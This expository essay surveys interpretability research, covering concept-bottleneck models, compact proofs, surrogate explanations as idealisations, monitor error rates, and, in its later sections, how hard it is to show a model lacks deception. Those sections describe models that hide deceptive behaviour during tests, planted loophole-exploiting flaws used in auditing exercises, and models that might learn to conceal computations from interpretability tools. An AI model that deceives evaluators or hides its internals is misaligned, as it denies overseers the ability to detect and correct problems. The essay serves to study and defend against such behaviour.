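Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, applied a similar idea on a larger scale in Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how the company trained it. Instead of writing strictly from left to right, the model starts with a block of 64 hidden tokens and fills them in over several steps. After the last transformer layer, a concept module splits the vector at each position into three parts:

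$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of directions for about 33,000 named concepts, which an automatic system had labelled in the training text. $\hat{u}$ is a similar sum for three times as many concepts that the model learned without names, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Since the model multiplies $h$ by a matrix to calculate token scores, each score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts.

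The split is exact because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder. Researchers could split the last vector of any transformer this way, so an exact sum is not enough to make a model readable. Readability depends on how much of the score comes from concepts that people understand. Madsen and colleagues trained the model to rely less on the remainder, and they report that concepts account for about 88% of the total size of the three contributions. But this figure includes unnamed concepts. If named concepts add 2 points to a token's score, unnamed ones add 7 and the remainder adds 1, concepts account for 90% of the total, but named concepts account for only 20%.

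A concept's name can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. Its label would be misleading even though its contribution to the score would be correct. The module explains only the last step, so it can show that a concept raised the score of "Austin" but not how the earlier layers computed that the concept applied. The researchers say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

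In return, the method seems much more efficient than sparse weights. The concept module makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters. On average, the model scored within about 10% of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The comparison comes from the company's own paper, and the models differed in training data and design, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts.

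For a fairer comparison, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the module. They conclude that it adds a small overhead that doesn't grow with scale. But they used the same concept library at every size, and it made up about 89% of the parameters in the 10-million-parameter models, which put the smallest readable models at a disadvantage. This disadvantage shrank as the models grew, making their predictions seem to improve unusually fast with scale. For models that write from left to right, the fitted curves imply that the version with concepts would eventually predict better (a minimum loss of 1.19 compared with 1.86). The estimates are very uncertain, and Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the small models probably make the curves too steep. The results suggest that the module is practical at moderate sizes, but they don't establish its overhead for much larger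 models.

Capability and readability conflicted more directly when they considered removing the remainder, which would have forced every prediction through the concepts. A smaller model did so much worse without the remainder that they kept it in Steerling.

Steering the model through its concepts was also harder than the design suggests. Near the end of the main training, the researchers tried to steer it toward 72 randomly chosen concepts, and another language model scored the results from 0 to 2. Strengthening a concept inside the model made it more prominent in the text than asking for it in the prompt did (1.07 versus 0.91), but the writing was much worse (0.97 versus 1.59). About a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. The researchers attribute the difficulty to the absence of such changes during training, and they added a steering phase to the next stage.

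### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

None of these methods gives a single measure of how much an explanation is worth. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose one: use the explanation to prove that a model reaches a certain accuracy, and see how much computation the proof takes. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method, researchers turn an explanation $E$ into a program $V$ that examines the model's weights $\theta$ and returns a guaranteed minimum:

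$$V(\theta, E) \le \text{accuracy of the model}$$

A good explanation should make this minimum close to the true accuracy and quick to calculate.

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on small transformers that find the largest number in a list. These models had one attention layer and no MLP layers. If each list contains four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Running the model on all of them gives its exact accuracy without understanding how it works.

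Suppose a researcher finds that the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. A program can check how much more the model attends to the larger number in each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible pairs, and how well it copies each number. The program can then combine these results to cover all the lists without running the model on each one.

The shorter proof is less exact because it has to assume the worst. For example, suppose attention to the largest number favours the right answer by at least 5 points, while attention to the others could favour a wrong answer by up to 10. If at least 80% of the attention goes to the largest number, the right answer wins by at least 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. If the program can guarantee only 60%, the result is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1, so it can't count the list as correct. The model may still get it right, because the worst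 attention and the worst copying might never occur together. Checking more combinations would give a higher guaranteed accuracy but take longer.

The researchers built proofs using different amounts of understanding of the model and found preliminary evidence that more understanding makes shorter proofs possible. They also found that the accuracy a proof guarantees can indicate how faithful an explanation is, since a proof based on a wrong description of the model has to allow for larger errors.

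A low guarantee doesn't necessarily mean that an explanation is bad, though. Part of the difficulty comes from small errors with no apparent pattern. An explanation that only approximates the weights might leave 100 errors of 0.1 each. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 1, but a proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, for a total of 10. Gross and colleagues found that such errors accumulate, which they identify as a key obstacle. They suggest that future work could estimate the typical error instead of guaranteeing the worst case.

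They also couldn't shorten the copying part of the proof by much, and their proofs didn't reveal anything qualitatively new about the models. Larger models with MLP layers would add more steps at which errors could accumulate, so it is unclear whether the method can work for them.

### Three costs behind one trade-off

People often speak of a trade-off between capability and interpretability, which can mean lost capability, extra computation or a less accurate explanation.

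Gao and colleagues' sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to match the capability of dense ones. On a fixed computing budget, a sparse model would therefore perform like a dense one trained with a hundredth to a thousandth of that budget.

An explanation can be inaccurate without making the model it explains less capable. For example, GPT-4 predicted text much worse when a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions replaced its activations. The drop measures how much the autoencoder failed to capture. People who used GPT-4 were unaffected because they still used the original model. They would lose capability only if a company replaced it with the altered version.

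Removing Steerling's remainder eliminates the unexplained part of each prediction but reduces the model's capability.

Rudin's claim that interpretable models can be equally accurate is only about capability. The sparse models predicted code as well as dense models did, which is consistent with the claim on a small scale. A readable language model could match today's best models and still be far too expensive for anyone to train.

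## When is an inexact explanation good enough?

If readable language models cost too much to train, researchers have to keep explaining existing models with surrogates that are partly wrong. These explanations can still be useful, because many good explanations in science are also partly false.

Physics students learn to calculate how fast a block accelerates down a slope without friction, although every real slope has some. With friction, the acceleration is

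$$a = g\,(\sin\theta - \mu\cos\theta)$$

Here $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²), $\theta$ is the angle of the slope, and $\mu$ measures the friction between the two surfaces. Ignoring friction means setting $\mu$ to zero, which gives an acceleration of 4.9 m/s² on a 30° slope. If $\mu$ is 0.02, as it might be on ice, the true acceleration is about 4.7 m/s², so the simple answer is nearly right. If $\mu$ is 0.6, a block at rest doesn't move. A physicist can work out beforehand where ignoring friction will fail.

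### Can a false model explain anything?

Philosophers of science call a deliberate falsehood of this kind an idealisation. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that surrogates such as LIME can explain AI systems in the same way. He is replying to what he calls the rationalisation objection, which says that a surrogate can offer only a plausible story about the original system because it computes its answers differently and sometimes gives different ones. Fleisher accepts that surrogates have both faults but argues that they can still explain, because the ideal gas law has the same faults. The law treats gas molecules as if they never interacted, which is false, but it is roughly right at low pressure, and people who learn it understand gases better.

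Some idealisations are much further from the truth. Vampire bats share blood with bats that failed to find any, which is hard to explain if natural selection favours selfish behaviour. Biologists explain it with a model in which pairs of bats meet repeatedly, and those that return favours do better in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions remove the effects of chance and sexual reproduction, which matter to real bats, so that the benefit of returning favours is easier to see.

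Fleisher looks for three signs that a falsehood is a useful idealisation rather than a mistake: it makes the model simple enough to understand, shows what makes no difference, and focuses attention on one pattern among many. He finds all three in LIME. Its linear model is simple, a weight of zero marks an input as unimportant, and it covers only small changes to the original input.

An inexact explanation can be wrong about which words matter. LIME can give "good" a weight of zero in "not good", even though deleting the word changes the classifier's score. Physicists can ignore interactions between gas molecules at low pressure because a more detailed theory shows that they have little effect there, but nothing similar justifies ignoring "good".

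Fleisher agrees that a simple falsehood isn't automatically a good idealisation. He wants researchers to judge surrogates as they judge scientific models, partly by whether their predictions come true. He also concedes that explanation methods often disagree and that successful uses may be rare now. He concludes only that no objection in principle rules these methods out.

*The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) reaches a similar position through a different argument: traditional philosophical accounts of explanation don't apply to opaque models, but simpler models suited to their users can still provide objective understanding indirectly. Fleisher says that Mittelstadt and colleagues (2019) also noticed that surrogates resemble scientific models, but took this as a reason to doubt most surrogates. Some philosophers also argue that the false parts of an idealised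 model are merely convenient, and that all the understanding comes from the true parts. If they are right, people who use a surrogate need to know which of its parts are true.

The standard in mechanistic research is stricter than the one in this debate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a mechanistic explanation to refer to things that exist in the network, and they contrast this with explanations that use idealisations to make a system easier to understand or predict. By their definition, a surrogate that gives the right answers through invented steps might be useful, but it wouldn't be a mechanistic explanation.

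### Telling an idealisation from a deception

In 2021, the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads travels only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) uses this assumption as an example of a failed idealisation. The institute later removed it because it put too much of the blame on farms. Suppose that a nature reserve receives 10 units of nitrogen from farms and 6 from roads, including 4 from roads more than 5 km away. Farms are responsible for 10/16 of the total, or about 63%. The model would leave out the 4 units from distant roads and attribute 10/12, or 83%, to farms.

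Sullivan argues that both the gas law and the nitrogen model contain falsehoods, so falsehood alone can't distinguish them. She proposes checking an explanation method in stages. Researchers should state its purpose, justify their way of simplifying for that purpose, and turn the standards behind it into a testable rule. They should also check that the people who receive the explanation understand its limits, as physicists do with the gas law. A person refused a bank loan probably doesn't know when LIME fails.

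For methods that claim to show what made the difference to a decision, she considers several possible rules. One requires the surrogate $e$ to give the same output as the original model $b$ for every input:

$$e(x) = b(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

LIME and SHAP fail this rule. In a comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method only approached 85% agreement with the original model. Meeting the rule wouldn't be enough anyway, because a method could meet it and still give the wrong reasons for the model's outputs.

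Another rule, elimination, tests the reasons directly. If the surrogate marks a set of inputs $I$ as irrelevant to a decision, removing any of them from the full set $X$ should leave the original's decision unchanged:

$$b(X \setminus Y) = b(X) \quad \text{for every } Y \subseteq I$$

The zero for "good" fails this test. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had applied the rule to LIME or SHAP, but she thinks the attacks that hid a classifier's use of race suggest that neither method satisfies it reliably. A weaker version would require a rule to hold only with some minimum probability. She thinks this could be enough to find faults in a model, but not to learn the actual reason for a decision.

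### One surrogate, different questions

These examples raise the questions of whether researchers know where the surrogate fails and whether the failure affects what they want to find out.

Researchers know some faults of the surrogate behind the Dallas explanation, such as its frozen attention and its poor reconstruction of unusual text. They can't derive a complete list of its faults from a more detailed theory, the way physicists can derive corrections to the gas law. But unlike physicists, they can run any experiment they like on the original model.

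These faults matter little if the question is whether Haiku uses a representation of Texas to reach "Austin". The surrogate suggested this step, and the intervention that produced "Sacramento" tested it on Haiku itself.

They matter much more if the question is how many steps Haiku takes from "Dallas" to "Austin". The cross-layer transcoder may have combined steps that Haiku takes separately, which would distort the count the researcher wants, much as the 5 km limit distorted the farms' share of the blame.

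In the "Aunt Sally" example, the attribution graph left out the most important part of the explanation. Readers can also misinterpret such omissions. Someone who knows the gas law, for example, might assume that anything missing from the graph is unimportant.

### What different uses require

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) judges explanations by how much they improve people's decisions. It reanalyses two experiments in which people made judgements with help from an AI system. In one, people tried to recognise deceptive hotel reviews, and all three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, they judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations added little to what they could work out on their own. An accurate explanation can therefore be of little use for a particular task.

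Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply a similar idea to mechanistic explanations, arguing that how precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose. A rough explanation may be enough to steer or monitor a model, while a guarantee about a critical system may require a very precise one.

An explanation can be least exact when researchers use it to find a hypothesis, because they can test the hypothesis on the original model afterwards. For example, a sparse autoencoder only had to direct researchers to a "toxic persona" feature, which they then found affected behaviour. If the feature had been irrelevant, they would have lost some time. But if a surrogate keeps missing the same kinds of feature, researchers may never think of some hypotheses.

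Steering requires an intervention that changes the behaviour without too many side effects. Researchers don't need to know how the model normally produces the behaviour, so the intervention could even work through a dormant pathway. But Barez and colleagues warn that steering can fail silently. A direction can stop working on new kinds of input without raising an error, so developers have to keep checking its effects while people use the model.

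For monitoring, knowing the error rates matters more than explaining the mechanism faithfully. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, then in a million conversations the monitor catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and also flags 9,999 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. It might still be useful for choosing which conversations to check more carefully, but it would be a poor basis for banning users. A simple classifier can do this job without a surrogate, and one detected harmful intent better than dictionary entries did. Either method could become less reliable when people start using the model differently.

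Predicting behavior in new situations is harder, because the surrogate has to respond to the change as the original model does. Compressed copies of the bracket models failed at this despite matching the originals on familiar inputs. The circuit for nested lists did better, because the researchers knew which quantity it relied on and could work out how a longer list would change it. A surrogate that matches outputs but doesn't identify such a quantity gives much less reason to trust its predictions.

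### Why absence is the hardest thing to show

A researcher needs only one convincing example to show that a model contains a mechanism for deception, but to show that it contains none, she has to rule out every way the model could deceive on any input.

Researchers who study a readable surrogate in place of the original model also need to know whether it has learned the original's mechanisms or only reproduces its behaviour. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem. If researchers find no "deception circuit" in the surrogate, the original could still have one, because it may reach the same outputs by different steps.

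Each kind of surrogate could lose such a mechanism. A cross-layer transcoder may skip the intermediate steps, a sparse autoencoder may miss a rare feature, and a circuit omits anything that the chosen prompts never activate. Any of these failures can happen without noticeably reducing how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's on the test data.

How reassuring a failed search should be depends on how often it would succeed if there were something to find. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the mechanism exists, and let $s$ be the probability that the search finds it if it does. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability after finding nothing is

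$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{p\,(1-s)}{p\,(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose that $p$ is 10%. A negative result lowers the probability to about 2% if the search finds 80% of such mechanisms, but only to about 8% if it finds 20%.

Nobody knows $s$ for a mechanism that nobody has seen, but researchers can estimate it by planting a flaw in a model and asking others to find it. Anthropic ran such an exercise, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). One team gave a model an undesirable tendency, such as exploiting a loophole in a task, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, and a flaw that arises by itself in training may be harder to find than a planted one.

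The search would be harder still if the model's internals adapted to it. Barez and colleagues suggest that capable models might learn to spread a computation over many components, or to hide information among other features, if developers deploy or publish their methods. They don't report that this has happened.

Barez and colleagues also suggest two ways to narrow the gap between a surrogate and the original. Researchers could swap internal values between inputs in both models and train the surrogate to respond as the original does. This is stricter than matching outputs, but it covers only the swaps that researchers try. Theorists could also look for a limit on how much the two models' internal computations can differ, given how well the surrogate reconstructs the original's activations. Barez and colleagues call this a promising research direction. Even with such a limit, researchers would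 still have to show that a deceptive mechanism couldn't fit within the remaining difference.

### Five dimensions of a good explanation

A single score can't tell researchers whether an explanation is good enough for all these uses. Barez and colleagues propose evaluating mechanistic claims along five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it asks | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of interventions? | correlation between the two |
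| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts explain? | share of prompts on which changing them has a clear effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive new random seeds, settings and wordings? | overlap between features found with different seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | performance lost when researchers remove them |
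| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | improvement in people's predictions of the model |

An explanation can be good in one respect and poor in another. Many dictionary entries have accurate labels but don't reappear when the dictionary is retrained from a different seed. Attribution graphs predict fairly well which interventions will have larger effects, but pruning makes the graphs less complete.

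Specificity is easy to overlook because a successful intervention looks convincing by itself. Barez and colleagues divide the effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the effects on that behaviour and on a set of control behaviours:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|s(S, B)|}{\sum_{B'} |s(S, B')|}$$

When researchers change parts of a model, the specificity of the change is the size of its effect on the target behaviour divided by the total size of its effects on all the behaviours measured. Suppose that suppressing a supposed deception feature reduces lying by 30 points, story-writing by 50 and joking by 20. Its specificity is 30/100, or 0.3. The feature might represent untrue statements in general, including harmless ones. A researcher who measured only lying would miss the effects on stories and jokes.

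Barez and colleagues recommend reporting all five dimensions, along with failures and comparisons with simple baselines. They acknowledge that this is expensive, especially when it involves studies with people, and that the passing score may have no theoretical basis. The framework also needs a defined behaviour and a set of prompts to test, so it can show that an explanation of refusal is weak, for example, but can't reveal a behaviour nobody thought to include.

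### Full understanding or useful parts?

Researchers disagree about how much of a model they should try to understand. Amodei argues for an ambitious long-term goal, a "brain scan" that would probably detect a wide range of problems in an advanced model, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. He points out that behavioural tests are least reliable for deception, because a deceptive model might behave well during the test. He also argues that seeing inside a model might let people block all the tricks that make it ignore its safeguards, which they can now find only by trying them.

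He credits Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to understand all the parts of a neural network, and with the observation that these systems are grown more than they are built. On this view, developers can't tell from the design what a model will do, so they have to study what training produced.

Amodei writes that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be about 3%. Both figures are uncertain, since the size of a dictionary is a poor guide to the number of features. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect "most model problems" by 2027.

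Barez and colleagues (2026) call this aim ambitious interpretability and are more doubtful that it is practical. Training cross-layer transcoders for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU hours, and they consider this intractable for frontier models. They also report an argument that waiting for complete understanding could be counterproductive, because it would delay useful applications and take resources from safeguards that work sooner.

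The main alternative is pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers work towards particular safety measures and judge progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable substitutes for the real goal. Google DeepMind's team used a practical test of this kind when it gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Such tests make it harder to mistake an appealing explanation for a useful one. But they favour methods for solving problems that researchers can already measure, and a method that could reveal an unknown problem might score badly.

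Amodei and Barez and colleagues disagree less than it may appear. Amodei says that understanding comes in degrees, and that each advance helps researchers diagnose problems better. He would combine his scan with other ways of training and testing models, much as a doctor uses an MRI scan alongside treatment. Barez and colleagues likewise want internal evidence to be one of several safeguards. They would generally let developers release models that meet well-defined practical thresholds, with possible exceptions where the stakes are high.

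In experiments, partial evidence from inside a model has already helped detect problems that behavioural tests missed or found later. Barez and colleagues describe models whose deceptive behaviour stayed hidden in standard tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) could detect this behaviour from the models' activations without fully explaining how it worked. In other research, features associated with emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour caused by narrow training) sometimes revealed the problem before behavioural tests did.

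In the deception experiments, however, researchers had created the hidden behaviour themselves and knew what they were looking for. An alarm from such a detector gives developers good reason to investigate, but before they can rely on the absence of an alarm, they need to know how often the detector would miss deception that nobody planted.
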